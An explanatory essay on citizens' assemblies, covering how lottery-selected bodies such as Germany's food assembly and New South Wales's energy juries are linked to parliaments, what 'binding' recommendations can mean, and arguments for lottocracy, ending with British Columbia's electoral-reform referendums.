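# Citizens' assemblies and binding policy on technology: how recommendations become law, and the limits for frontier AI

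## What a citizens' assembly is, and what it would mean for its recommendations to bind

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually between 50 and 200, chosen by lottery to study a public question over several weekends and recommend what should happen. Political scientists call selection by lottery "sortition". Organisers usually adjust the draw until the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. A commissioning body, most often a government or a parliament, sets the question and receives the report. Assemblies are one kind of mini-public, a term for any group of citizens chosen by lottery to learn about, discuss and judge a public question. The most common kind is the citizens' jury, which has a few dozen people and meets for about four days.

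The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps the longest-running count of deliberative processes. Its *Citizen participation and deliberation* records 716 in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. Germany alone launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026), which summarises a yearly count by the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie (More Democracy). These counts include all types of mini-public, not only full-scale citizens' assemblies. Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, found only six full-scale assemblies among 282 processes up to October 2019. Authorities often convened mini-publics on new technologies between 1995 and 2005 and did so less often afterwards, but technology was still one of the three most common subjects at national level in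 her data.

Most citizens' assemblies only advise, so an assembly can do its work well and change nothing. There is fairly good evidence that they do their work well. People Powered, an organisation that promotes such methods, summarised 66 studies in *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*. It reports that assemblies "reliably" increase members' knowledge and political confidence, but only that they "can" affect governments. The first assembly commissioned by the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, met in 2023 and 2024 to discuss food policy. Sack, Marx and colleagues (2025) evaluated it for the Bundestag in *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Abschlussbericht Teil 2*. They judged that parliament's handling of the assembly's report largely met their standards of transparency and fairness, but found no measurable change in policy. Their institute publishes the yearly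 German count with Mehr Demokratie, which helped to run the assembly, so they may be inclined to judge it favourably. Their finding of no effect therefore deserves more trust than their praise for the procedure.

### From the lottery to the report

The Bundestag set up the food assembly on 10 May 2023 with six guiding questions, including where the state should act and where it should not. According to the members' report, the *Bürgergutachten* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), organisers drew 84 municipalities at random, then 19,327 residents aged 16 or over from the local population registers, and wrote to them. About one in nine, or 2,220, volunteered.

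Volunteers are not representative of the population. About 71.5% of them had a tertiary education, against a target of 26.3%. An algorithm therefore put together 1,000 possible assemblies of 160 people, each matching the population by age, sex, state, size of municipality, education and, at the Bundestag's request, the share of vegetarians and vegans. On 21 July 2023 the Bundestag's president, Bärbel Bas, publicly drew one of them, number 187. This method corrects the imbalances that the organisers measured, but not any other differences between the one person in nine who agrees to take part and the eight who do not.

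The members met for three weekends in Berlin and six evenings online between 29 September 2023 and 14 January 2024. Eleven academics nominated by the parliamentary groups advised on the choice of experts so that opposing views would be heard, and members could propose experts of their own. Fact-checkers were available to any group that wanted a claim checked. Members also visited a ministry canteen, a dairy farm and a food bank's distribution centre, and had to shop for a family dinner for four on nine euros.

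Most of the discussion took place in groups of seven or eight with a professional facilitator. Organisers reshuffled the groups at random until the drafting stage, when members could choose their topic. The final report could hold no more than nine recommendations, so the material was cut in stages. More than 70 suggested topics became seven fields, of which members kept three; later, 69 proposed measures became nine bundles and then twelve drafts. Education got little support in the choice of fields after members heard that it is a matter for the states and that advice to the Bundestag would have no effect. Several members complained about this, and education returned at the end as an extra, general recommendation. The small group on a sugar tax split evenly, so organisers let it write one draft in favour and one against, neither of which reached the final nine.

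By the last weekend 18 members had left, and illness and a rail strike kept others at home, so 113 voted. A recommendation needed yes votes from more than half of those entitled to vote. Members then scored each one that passed from 1 to 6 for importance, and the nine rated most important became the core of the report. Support for these nine ranged from 70.8% to 88.5%, and free lunches for all children ranked first.

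This process was large and long for a deliberative process. Chwalisz, who led the OECD's work on citizen participation, found an average of 3.7 full meeting days over 6.6 weeks. About half of the cases with a known preparation time needed twelve weeks or more before the first meeting. Česnulaitytė put the average cost of a citizens' assembly at €1.82 million and of a citizens' jury at about €67,000. The assembly figure is based on at most six cases, so a single expensive one could have raised it considerably.

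### Bound to reply, bound to vote, bound to enact

The Bundestag debated the report on 14 March 2024 and sent it to its committee on food and agriculture, which held four public hearings. The governing coalition collapsed that November. The nearest thing to an official answer is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstandsbericht des Ausschusses für Ernährung und Landwirtschaft* (2025), a progress report from the committee dated 30 January 2025, less than four weeks before an early election. The new parliament referred the recommendations back to committee that September. Two years after the handover, none of the nine recommendations was in force, according to *‘I googled it first’* (2026), an interview with two of the assembly's members. One of them, Biggy Kewitsch, asked that future assemblies get clear commitments in advance on how parliament will handle the recommendations, when it will give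 feedback, and what steps it plans.

She asks for a binding promise, though a modest one. People use the word "binding" for at least three different promises, and arguments about assemblies often go wrong because the two sides mean different ones.

- An authority that is *bound to reply* must answer each recommendation, often by a deadline and with reasons. It may answer no.
- An authority that is *bound to put to a vote* must bring the recommendation before the legislature or the electorate, and either may reject it.
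- An authority that is *bound to enact* must turn the recommendation into law or practice, whatever it thinks of it.

Specialists also use "binding" in other senses. Merkel, Milačić and Schäfer (2021), in *Citizens’ Assemblies*, want every assembly to have "a binding, transparent goal", which fixes its task but not its outcome.

A parliament can often accept a duty to reply to an assembly's recommendations, or to vote on them, by resolution or through its own rules of procedure, because the final decision stays where the constitution put it. A duty to enact the recommendations would move that decision to the assembly. Constitutions usually reserve it for an elected legislature, or for voters in a referendum, on the reasoning that people who live under a law should be able to choose and dismiss those who make it. Voters can neither elect an assembly's members nor remove them. Under Germany's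 constitution, the Basic Law, only the federal government, members of the Bundestag or the chamber of the states may introduce a federal bill, and members of the Bundestag are free from orders and instructions when they vote on it. A resolution obliging them to pass an assembly's text would conflict with that freedom, so a duty to enact would very probably need a constitutional amendment.

The Christian Democrat Philipp Amthor made the political version of this argument in parliament. *Bundestag discussed Citizens' Assembly recommendations* reports his view that representation is "not a question of chance, but of parliamentary procedures", and that an assembly's proposals should get the same treatment as any other submission from citizens. The second claim goes well beyond the first, since someone can believe that only parliament makes law and still think that 160 people who gave up three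 weekends at parliament's request have earned a reasoned answer. Democratic theorists disagree about whether assemblies should ever have the power to enact laws, and both sides have serious arguments.

### Five steps, and what a duty is worth at each

To become law and stay in effect, a recommendation first needs an official reply that takes it up, and then someone entitled to introduce a bill must draft and introduce one. The legislature must pass the bill, ministries and agencies must carry out the law with a budget, and the law must survive the next change of government. The German recommendations have not got past the first two steps. Karen Bömelburg, the other member in the 2026 interview, finds this hard to understand, because a minimum age for buying energy drinks would cost nothing and because, by her account, there was agreement that supermarkets should have to pass on edible food.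 The order of the steps can also vary. In Germany, the government changed while the recommendations were still in committee.

As an invented example, if each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, about 33% of recommendations (0.8⁵) survive all five. A duty to reply that makes the first step certain raises this to about 41% (0.8⁴). The same calculation applies to the stronger duties, if a duty to vote guarantees a draft bill and a duty to enact also guarantees its passage.

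| What the authority must do | Steps that become certain | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 33% |
| Reply | reply | 41% |
| Put to a vote | reply, draft bill | 51% |
| Enact | reply, draft bill, legislative vote | 64% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They also overstate the effect of a duty to reply, since a rule can require an answer without requiring a favourable one. Even under a duty to enact, more than a third of the recommendations fail in this example, because ministries can carry out a law badly and a later majority can repeal it.

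The result depends on assuming that the steps are independent and equally hard. They are not independent, because a government that likes a proposal will help it at every stage. Suppose half the recommendations are welcome and have a 0.95 chance of passing each step, while the unwelcome half have a 0.65 chance. The average chance per step is still 0.8, but overall survival rises to about 44%, nearly all of it from the welcome half, and guaranteeing a reply adds only five percentage points instead of eight. The steps are also not equally hard. If four steps have a 0.8 chance and the draft bill has a 0.2 chance, about 8% of recommendations survive. Guaranteeing a reply raises this to 10%, while guaranteeing a draft bill raises it to 41%. A duty helps most at the step where recommendations are most likely to fail. In the German case that was probably the passage from committee hearing to bill,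 where no duty applied.

### Coupling

Theorists of democracy use the term "coupling" for the links through which one place of political discussion influences another. Examples include a hearing at which assembly members explain their proposals to a committee, a minister's duty to answer them, and press coverage that legislators read.

Researchers on mini-publics used to concentrate on single forums, asking whether the members resembled the population, whether everybody got to speak and whether opinions shifted for good reasons. The food assembly would do well by these measures, which shows that they are incomplete. *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), a chapter by Fung, Mansbridge, Thompson and several other theorists, proposed that scholars judge the system as a whole, including parliaments, media, associations and schools, because no single forum can do everything that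 democracy needs from discussion. Citizens have to find out what is true, keep some respect for each other and reach decisions in which everyone counts equally, and different parts of the system can contribute to each of these. *Deliberative systems thinking*, an introduction by the British participation charity Involve, describes the same move away from "disconnected, one-off processes". On this view, an assembly's quality depends partly on what the rest of the system does with its work.

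The 2012 chapter describes failures in which parts of a system are either decoupled, so that good reasons from one never reach another, or coupled so tightly that one merely repeats another and no longer corrects its mistakes. An assembly that a ministry steers towards the answer it already wants has plenty of influence but no value as a second opinion. A case for binding recommendations therefore has to account for the fact that more coupling is not always better.

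The German food assembly had strong links to parliament and the press but hardly any to the bills that the government was already preparing. Seventeen members of parliament from all the parliamentary groups came to the second weekend and discussed the draft measures with the citizens. Sack and colleagues attribute the committee's willingness to take the report seriously partly to such contact. News coverage was extensive. The assembly also lacked time, since it first met about two years into a four-year parliamentary term. The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks calls links set up on purpose, by rule or procedure, "designed coupling", and the evaluators' advice for future assemblies amounts to more of it. They want the Bundestag to settle how it will handle recommendations before it invites anyone, to tie the assembly more closely to legislation already under way, and to commission it in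 the first year of a term.

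## Tying an advisory assembly to a parliament or government by design

Hendriks (2015), in *Coupling citizens and elites in deliberative systems*, developed the idea of designed coupling from one case, in which a parliamentary committee in New South Wales, Australia, attached two citizens' juries to one of its inquiries. She wanted to address the fact that citizens' forums seldom have any contact with the places where politicians deliberate. Her earlier research report on the same case, *Elected Representatives and Democratic Innovation* (2013), cites a survey that asked members of the Bundestag about a mini-public on genetic diagnostics. Of 668 members, 78 returned the questionnaire, and only 19% of those, about fifteen people, knew of the event.

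Her remedy changes who takes part in the discussion before a decision without changing who makes it. Parliamentary committees are an obvious place to try this, because they examine policy in detail and already invite evidence from the public, though most of it comes from experts and affected groups. *Connecting citizens to legislative deliberations* (2015) argues that committees with better ways of engaging people would hear interests beyond those of their members' constituencies and of lobby groups.

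### Two juries inside a parliamentary inquiry

In late 2011 the state's energy minister asked the Public Accounts Committee, which normally follows up the Auditor General's reports, to examine the economics of generating electricity. The committee had six members, four from the governing Liberal and National parties, one from the Labor opposition and one independent. It held two public hearings, received 39 written submissions, and visited a coal plant, a gas plant and a wind farm. Its chair, Jonathan O'Dea, also wanted to hear from people who would never write a submission, so with the committee's support he approached the newDemocracy Foundation, which promotes and runs mini-publics.

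The foundation invited 8,000 randomly selected residents and formed two juries from those who responded, one in Sydney and one in the country town of Tamworth. The 54 jurors met four or five times over ten weeks between June and August 2012. The committee asked both juries to agree on how to rank alternative forms of energy generation by preference, on the barriers to adopting them, and on a course of action. The committee considered the two jury reports on 6 September and published its own report in late November, with the jury reports as appendices.

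Hendriks interviewed six members of parliament (MPs) before the juries and again in November, interviewed the foundation's convener once, and watched the politicians at one of the Tamworth meetings. Before the juries, most of the MPs were cautiously optimistic and thought of the juries as a sort of focus group. One objected that the jurors would stop being typical once they had been "treated with information". The designers intended the juries to find out what people would think after studying the question, so the objection would make sense only if the aim were to measure what the public thinks now. Hendriks found that most of the MPs did not appreciate what the juries contributed through deliberation and learning.

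Four members went to Tamworth. They treated the visit as a publicity opportunity, giving interviews to radio, television and the local newspaper, and were surprised by how much the jurors knew. They saw little deliberation because the jurors spent most of the visit listening to experts over a video link, and a few of the politicians left wanting to hear similar experts themselves. By November most of the MPs supported the method. One thought the juries had influenced the committee's report more than any other single source, while two thought they had received no more weight than an ordinary submission. Another valued the jurors' work as a reminder to keep energy costs low, although neither jury had made that a major concern. Hendriks doubted that every member had read the recommendations.

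The juries influenced some of the committee's 24 recommendations. The committee asked the minister to pass on the Sydney jury's idea that a federal fund, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, should pay to extend the grid to renewable sources. It also asked the government to consider similar deliberative processes on other issues. The juries disagreed about nuclear power, and the committee sided with Sydney in asking the minister to raise the subject with Australia's other governments. It also adopted uncontroversial ideas about managing demand and protecting disadvantaged consumers.

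The committee did not adopt the jurors' recommendations that contradicted government policy. The Tamworth jury wanted renewable energy targets well above the national goal of 20% by 2020, and the committee declined. The jury also rejected coal seam gas because it did not trust the technology, and the committee proposed a public information campaign about the gas. APPEA (2012), the petroleum industry's association, welcomed the report's treatment of gas. The jurors also wanted the state to keep the electricity network. The committee made no recommendation on the network, but recommended further privatisation of generation. One MP told Hendriks that the jurors' ideas often got into the report "when there's no complicating factors".

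The government replied in June 2013. On deliberative processes, it pointed to a planned consumer advocacy body and a website listing its consultations. On the grid, it deferred to a review by the Australian Energy Market Commission and promised to explore federal funding if any became available. The newDemocracy Foundation's *Citizens' Jury on Energy Generation (2012)* presents the reply as clearly drawing on the jurors' work and lists five recommendations connected to the reply. Such connections are weak evidence of influence, though, since a government can agree with a jury on something it already planned to do. The reply contained no new commitment on the points that Hendriks traced.

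The link to the committee also meant that the government answered the committee's recommendations and did not need to answer proposals the committee had left out, such as public ownership of the network or the higher targets. The jurors most needed a reasoned reply on those proposals.

Hendriks concludes that linking an assembly to a parliament by design takes more than rules and procedures. It also needs leaders and champions who can persuade colleagues to work in unfamiliar ways. In New South Wales, O'Dea proposed the juries, coached his colleagues, and shaped the final report with the committee's staff. Hendriks thinks it unlikely that the juries would have featured so prominently without him. She also credits the novelty of the method and the obligation that members felt towards people who had given up their weekends. Rules can require politicians to attend a meeting, but they cannot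 keep the method novel after repeated use. Nine years later, O'Dea was Speaker of the state's lower house and still recommending the approach to other committees. In the newDemocracy Foundation's *New Options For Parliamentary Committees* (2021), he recommended it "for the right project" and with the foundation's philanthropic support, which suggests that it had not become routine.

Hendriks's evidence comes from one case with six politicians, and the foundation that ran the juries paid for the research. The committee was also unusually free of party conflict, and one member told her that the method would not work on some other committees. Her finding that MPs warmed to the juries therefore doesn't show how a hostile committee would behave.

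### Why defenders of designed coupling would keep assemblies advisory

The New South Wales case still supports a serious argument for leaving the last word with elected politicians. The two juries answered the same question using the same online library of documents, and disagreed about nuclear power. A duty to enact both reports would have been impossible to fulfil, and a duty to enact either one would have made energy policy depend on the choice of town. Larger assemblies' conclusions should vary less from one draw to the next, but they will still vary because the people, experts and discussions differ. Somebody has to decide what to do with conflicting advice, and voters can at least remove politicians who decide badly.

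Advisory status also affects whether politicians agree to an assembly. One of the MPs preferred juries to citizen-initiated referendums because juries did not involve handing over power. If the committee had been obliged to carry out whatever the jurors proposed, its members would have had good reason to refuse the project, narrow the question or take control of the choice of experts. Giving jurors less power may therefore allow them a freer discussion. Nobody tested this inference in New South Wales, but it fits Hendriks's earlier interviews in Germany and the Netherlands, where she reports that politicians tended to support deliberative processes as far as the results suited their own position.

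A refusal can also be useful if it is public. The committee printed the jurors' reports with its own, so any reader could see that the Tamworth jurors had wanted a public network and that the committee had avoided the subject. But few people read the appendices of a committee report, and even fewer change their vote because of them, so an advisory assembly needs links to the parliament or government that make refusals visible.

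### What each link does and how it can fail

The earliest of these links is an agreement between the authority and the organisers on the assembly's question. It lets the assembly work on something that the authority has the legal power to do and is about to decide. This helps most with the second of the five steps, since a ministry that is already preparing a bill can use the answer. But the authority may leave out whatever it does not want to discuss. *Designing Democratic Innovations as Deliberative Systems* (Boswell, Dean and Smith, 2019) summarises a long-running criticism that citizens in officially commissioned processes rarely control the agenda, the design or the choice of participants. Members may also find that the question is the wrong one, so the agreement should probably let them change it if they give reasons.

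Attending an assembly can make politicians more willing to take up a recommendation and perhaps to sponsor a bill. In New South Wales, this seems to have worked through personal obligation. One member said that he wanted the jurors to know that the committee had heard them, and that he would not normally feel this about written submissions. The effect is limited to the politicians who attend, and it ends when they leave parliament. Politicians can also influence a discussion by joining it, or, as at Tamworth, attend mainly for publicity.

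A duty to respond makes it a breach of a rule for an authority not to answer an assembly's recommendations, and a deadline prevents the authority from waiting until an election has shifted attention elsewhere. Scotland's 2019 climate change act required ministers to set up a citizens' assembly on climate change and to publish, within six months of receiving its report, how they intended to respond to its recommendations. The assembly met in 2020 and 2021, and the government published its response.

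Einhauser (2025), in a master's thesis, *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, examined each of the Scottish recommendations and asked whether the government would have made the same decisions without the assembly. She combined interviews and a survey of experts with a comparison of Scottish policy before and after. Most of the recommendations were more ambitious than existing policy, but she found that they had no impact on national climate policy decisions. She suggests that this was mainly because the government that had commissioned them gave them too little support, and possibly also because some were of poor quality. Her judgement of what would have happened without the assembly rests partly on expert opinion, so finding no impact at all is a strong claim for this method. Even if some recommendations did have an impact, the duty to respond would still look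 weak by itself.

Einhauser's thesis also shows how a government's response can mislead. Andrews and colleagues studied the Scottish assembly shortly after the government responded and found its recommendations largely in line with previous policy. According to Einhauser, they seem to have relied on the government's own account, whereas she compared the recommendations with the policies themselves. An authority with a duty to respond can meet it by claiming that it already does what the citizens ask. A stricter rule could require it to name the existing measure, the minister in charge and any remaining gap between the measure and the recommendation, so that outsiders can check the claim.

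The Brussels parliament goes further and puts politicians and residents on the same committees. *Deliberative Policy (Sub)System* (Anđelković and Tepavac, 2026) reports that each of these deliberative committees has 45 residents chosen by lottery and 15 members of parliament. A petition from at least 1,000 people can start one. The residents' votes on the final recommendations are advisory, and the politicians' votes decide the outcome. Of all the devices, this one comes closest to the step where the German recommendations stalled, because some of the people who discussed a proposal can introduce a bill. It may also build trust between residents and politicians.

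The weakness of a committee that mixes politicians and residents is that politicians are used to arguing in public and most residents are not. If organisers randomly divided the committee into tables of eight, each table would have two politicians on average, and only about one table in twelve would have none. Facilitators can limit how long the politicians talk, but they cannot stop residents from deferring to someone who knows the procedure and will cast a deciding vote. Anđelković and Tepavac therefore stress a clear division of roles and political neutrality.

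Members can also follow up their own recommendations after the authority has replied, through the bill, the vote and the early stages of implementation. They are well placed to notice when a ministry has kept a proposal's name but changed its content. In New South Wales, about fifteen jurors had lunch with the politicians in October 2012, a month before the committee published its report, and Hendriks describes no further role for them. Anđelković and Tepavac suggest an independent commission that represents the assembly and tracks how officials and interest groups change the policy during drafting. They cite the UK's Brexit assembly, which had no formal tracking and whose influence on the negotiations remains unclear. Former members have jobs and lack both staff and the right to see drafts, so their monitoring is likely to fade without money and access.

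A permanent secretariat mainly helps recommendations get implemented and survive a change of government. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, whose parliament created a standing system of citizen dialogue by law in 2019, full-time officials run the lotteries and assist a council of 24 citizens that oversees what parliament does with recommendations. Paid staff can keep a record for years and hand it on to new members and new governments. They can record that a ministry has done nothing, but they cannot make it act, and they may be lenient if they work for the body whose promises they track. Anđelković and Tepavac credit the Belgian system with a strong effect on policy but say that its success depends on support from all parties.

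### How close the links should be

The Finnish political scientist Maija Setälä combined several of these devices in a 2017 article, *Connecting deliberative mini-publics to representative decision making*. She recommended that parliaments use mini-publics regularly under standing rules, that citizens and representatives meet, that representatives respond publicly to the recommendations, and that citizens be able to scrutinise the decision afterwards. Elected politicians could still reject the recommendations, but they would have to explain themselves more often and to better-informed people. These links depend on politicians' reputations, so they should work best where the press and the opposition pay attention, and worst on technical matters that neither follows.

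Jonathan Kuyper and Fabio Wolkenstein, in *Complementing and correcting representative institutions* (2019), first ask what is wrong with the institutions that an assembly is supposed to help. On this approach, how closely an assembly should be tied to a parliament depends on the problem. A committee that works well but hears mostly from organised interests can probably benefit from a jury inside its inquiry, as in New South Wales. When politicians have a personal stake in the answer, for instance on electoral rules or party funding, close links would let them steer the body that is meant to correct them, so a looser connection looks safer. But someone has to diagnose the problem first, and the politicians who would commission the assembly are unlikely to conclude that they are the cause.

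Anđelković and Tepavac propose to vary the distance over time. They argue that an assembly should be autonomous at the start of the policy process, when independence matters most for the quality of the discussion, and closely tied to other actors at the end, when somebody settles the text. A legal framework is the precondition, and on top of it they set six conditions for making mini-publics a regular part of policymaking:

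1. Citizens can start a deliberative process themselves.
2. The design fits the policy and the place, for instance through a stratified lottery that ensures seats for groups that the policy affects most.
3. The discussion is good, which organisers can check with surveys, interviews and standard measures.
4. The assembly issues a broad framework of recommendations that recognises several values as legitimate without ranking them, and other actors who depart from it have to justify themselves.
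5. Watchdogs and people from the assembly monitor what happens to the policy.
6. Before the authority adopts the policy, some of the original members vet the final draft together with officials, interest groups and other parties.

This is the most complete of the proposals, and changing the distance during the process is better than keeping it fixed. Anđelković and Tepavac call the conditions necessary, but they derive them from democratic theory and illustrative cases, without comparing successful assemblies with failed ones. A recommendation that became law after an assembly without a citizens' initiative would count against the first condition. The Irish assemblies, which parliament set up, are an obvious place to look for one.

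The fourth condition may even make cherry-picking easier, because an authority that receives an unranked set of values can choose the ones it likes and truthfully claim to be working within the framework. The Bundestag's food assembly ranked its nine proposals by importance, so anyone could see if parliament took up the ninth and dropped the first. The sixth condition puts a few lay members in a room with professional negotiators when interest groups have most to gain from changing the text. Anđelković and Tepavac acknowledge the risk that elites take over such forums, citing experience in Portugal. They also accept that no set of conditions can achieve legitimacy, inclusiveness, good discussion and influence on policy at once.

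### What designed links can cost

Politicians value a jury partly because it protects them, and it protects them more when it looks more independent. One of the New South Wales MPs said that following a jury's verdict allowed a politician to decide with "some impunity". This is harmless if the politician does follow the jurors. But a government that chooses the question, the timing and the experts, and then quotes the result as the voice of ordinary people, gets the same protection for a decision it had already made. Boswell and colleagues report a standing criticism that public authorities adopt mini-publics mostly to legitimise and control a debate. Closer links between an assembly and an authority give the authority more opportunities to do this.

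The MPs in New South Wales considered it essential that an outside body run the juries, but that body, newDemocracy, had fairly close political links of its own. Eco-Business' *Citizens’ jury puts nuclear on the table* reported that its members included a former premier of Western Australia and Nick Greiner, who chaired Infrastructure NSW at the time. There is no sign that this affected the jurors, whose reports contradicted government policy on several points. Another member of the committee thought that the chair's relationship with the foundation might have become too close at times. The champion whom Hendriks considers indispensable may therefore also threaten the juries' independence. One of the chair's colleagues opposed making juries permanent, arguing that if the bureaucracy ran them routinely, they would lose the distance from government that made the jurors credible.

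Some scholars object that designed links distract attention from the links people make for themselves. Hendriks distinguishes the two in *‘Coupling’*, a summary of her article, but says little more about self-generated links. Boswell and colleagues cite several studies in which official forums crowded out existing civic activity, and conclude that a new forum should fit into existing networks and do a job that nobody else is doing.

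They examined one attempt to apply that principle, NHS Citizen. NHS England, which runs the health service there, began the scheme after a 2012 law gave it a duty to engage the public. The organisers planned three stages. They would first map the conversations about health care that people were already having, online and offline. An open website would then let anyone raise and discuss issues, and a citizens' jury would choose the most important ones for an assembly of about 250 people, held twice a year with NHS England's board attending. At each assembly the board would also account for what it had done about earlier issues. Established patient groups were wary of the scheme, partly because they feared it would replace them.

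Hendriks later turned to informal links herself. *Mending Democracy* (2020), which she wrote with Selen Ercan and John Boswell, includes a study of the Knitting Nannas Against Gas, a group of mostly older women in New South Wales who campaigned against coal seam gas by knitting in public places, including outside politicians' offices. Because the group had not been commissioned, nobody could narrow its question or set it aside. But such a link lasts only as long as people keep it up, and it favours those with time, confidence and a strong opinion. The lottery in Sydney and Tamworth was meant to reach everyone else, and a jury chosen this way has no contact with a committee unless someone arranges it.

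## The case for giving assemblies power to decide

Designed coupling leaves the decision with elected politicians, which is why the New South Wales committee could drop whatever contradicted government policy. Some theorists want people chosen by lottery to decide instead. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, proposed this in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and developed it in his book *Lottocracy* (2024). Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, makes a related case in *Open Democracy* (2020). Both think elections cause the problems advisory assemblies are supposed to correct, but they stress different faults in elections.

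### Guerrero's argument from capture

Guerrero (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, begins with what voters know. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Elected politicians serve the public reliably only if voters can punish them for bad decisions, which requires voters to know what the politicians did and whether it was good.
2. Most voters know neither. Their ignorance is reasonable, because policy is complicated and a single vote almost never changes a result.
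3. Politicians whom nobody monitors end up serving the people and companies with the most money and power, which Guerrero calls capture.
4. Members chosen by lottery have no campaign to fund and no re-election to worry about, and they leave before an interest group can turn them into long-term allies.
5. Ordinary people who spend years on one subject, with good pay and access to experts, can learn enough to decide it.

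He concludes that legislatures chosen by lottery would probably make better laws than elected ones, and that they should enact those laws themselves. Politicians who mostly hear from an industry's experts can sincerely come to share its views, so capture in his sense does not require dishonesty. If he is right, an advisory assembly is a weak remedy, because captured politicians would choose which of its recommendations to adopt.

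In 2021 Alexander Guerrero imagined thirty federal legislatures for the United States, each with 300 members and responsible for one subject, such as energy or immigration. Members would serve three-year terms for perhaps $500,000 a year. They would hear from experts and interest groups, consult the public, and pass laws alone or with the executive's agreement. His 2024 book describes twenty bodies of 450 people each, according to Greene's review, *Lottocracy* (2026).

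The claim about ignorance has the best evidence, because political scientists have documented ignorance for decades. Guerrero himself says the evidence is mixed on how closely politicians follow their voters. The last two steps are predictions, because no large modern country has chosen its lawmakers by lottery.

He also claims that such a body would represent the public, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. An elected politician is supposed to follow her voters' views, whereas the views a randomly chosen member forms after months of study are evidence of what people like her would think if they had studied the subject too. A random sample of 300 has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so a 70% vote is good evidence of what an informed public would want, but a 52% vote is hardly any. This margin assumes that everyone invited takes part.

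### Landemore's argument from equal access

Landemore's argument starts from the view that people rule themselves only if they have an equal chance to set the agenda, join the discussion and vote. She told Resilience that elections cannot provide this because they shut out people who are too ordinary or too shy to stand up in front of others.

Her other premise is that a group with varied experience should make better decisions than a group of similar people, because politics is so uncertain that nobody knows in advance whose knowledge will matter. In the Swissinfo interview *Parliaments project a distorted image of people and their problems*, she gives the example of a poet, a mathematician and a cook who build on each other's strengths, though she would not want the poet or the cook to perform surgery. A lottery with regular rotation provides both equal access and variety. She therefore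 concludes that lawmaking belongs with "open mini-publics" of 150 to 1,000 people, who would sit for a few days to a few years and stay connected to everyone else through online platforms and referendums.

The argument from variety is weaker in politics, where people often disagree about goals. In a 2022 symposium on the book, introduced by Jane Mansbridge, the philosopher Joshua Cohen pointed out that a theorem Landemore relies on assumes that everyone in the group wants the same thing. Variety can help a group find the best route to an agreed goal, but it may do little for people who disagree about the goal.

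Cohen also asked Landemore whether she wanted to replace elected parliaments or supplement them. She answered that her model is an alternative, although she expects real reforms to produce mixtures and would accept an elected executive subordinate to the legislature. But she wants elected bodies to give up serious powers. If a country adds bodies chosen by lottery and leaves parliament's powers unchanged, she expects the two to dispute each other's legitimacy until neither can act. This is a reason to settle in advance who decides what, in modest reforms as much as in hers.

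### Giving an assembly part of the decision

Few parliaments would give up lawmaking altogether, but an assembly can have the power to force a decision or to make a limited one. An automatic referendum puts the assembly's proposal to voters without politicians having to approve the text. Landemore thinks the whole system needs mass votes of some kind to be legitimate, and she is open to laws requiring them on certain subjects. A referendum also partly answers the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that binding assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly to their judgement.

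An assembly could instead have the right to bring a bill to a parliamentary vote. Parliament could then not leave the bill in committee, as the Bundestag did with the food recommendations. Parliaments may resist even weaker obligations. In a debate on democratic renewal in 2017 and 2018, the Flemish Green Party proposed a bill that would let 80,000 signatures call a citizens' assembly. The assembly would examine the petitioners' proposal and could amend it before it went to parliament. The bill lost heavily, although most Flemish parties had said they supported mini-publics in some form.

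The last possibility is to let a lottery body decide alone within a fixed remit or budget. A city council could, for example, set aside €5 million and promise to fund whatever projects an assembly chose. Michigan went further on one subject in 2018, when its voters amended the state constitution to create a commission of 13 citizens that draws electoral districts. The secretary of state picks the members at random from applicants, with fixed numbers of Democrats, Republicans and people who belong to neither party. Their maps become law without a vote in the legislature. The commission is too small and too dependent on volunteers to count as a representative sample of the state, but it shows that people chosen by lottery can make binding decisions where politicians have an obvious conflict of interest.

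### British Columbia's automatic referendum

The Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly to resolve the same kind of conflict of interest. In 2004 it brought together 160 residents and a chair to decide whether the province should change its electoral system. Organisers drew one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts and added two Indigenous members. The government promised to put any proposal for change to a referendum at the next provincial election.

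The members of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform spent the first months of the year studying electoral systems. They heard 383 speakers at fifty public hearings in May and June, and received 1,603 written submissions. In September and October they narrowed the choice to two alternatives, and preferred the single transferable vote (STV) to a mixed system by 123 to 31. Under STV, voters rank the candidates in a riding that elects several representatives, and any votes a candidate does not need go to those voters' next choices. The members then rejected the existing system by 142 to 11 and voted by 146 to 7 to recommend their version of STV, called BC-STV. Their final report gave fairer results and more choice for voters among its reasons, and included the exact question that would appear on the ballot.

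On 17 May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal (57.3% according to Participedia, a database of participatory processes). This fell short of the 60% the government had legislated for a binding result. FairVote's *BC-STV* explains that the proposal also needed a majority in 60% of the ridings. It won majorities in 77 of the 79, according to Policy Options. In the previous election, in 2001, the governing Liberals had won 77 of the 79 seats with almost the same share of the vote.

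The government was still free to adopt the system after a result below the threshold. Julian West, a leader of the campaign for STV, told The Tyee (2005) that missing 60% did not mean the referendum had failed. Premier Gordon Campbell chose to hold a second referendum, which took place in May 2009 with public money for campaigns on both sides. This time only about 39% voted yes.

The proposal therefore failed in 2005 because it missed the threshold, and in 2009 because voters rejected it. The political scientist Christopher Achen, a critic of Landemore in the 2022 symposium, thinks the 2005 result should not impress anyone. He cites an observer who described a public "silence" around that vote, and argues that support collapsed once people heard more about the proposal. He also says that well-educated people had more than double their proportional share of seats in the assembly. Landemore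 replies that quotas and payments can reduce such distortions, and that elected parliaments are much less representative.

Achen's reading is plausible, but not the only one. By 2009, voters were also four years further from the lopsided 2001 result, which had made the old system look bad. Either way, about 95% of the members who voted supported a proposal that well under two thirds of the public accepted. Landemore and Guerrero can explain the gap by what the members had learned, but the proposal still needed the support of voters who had not learned it.

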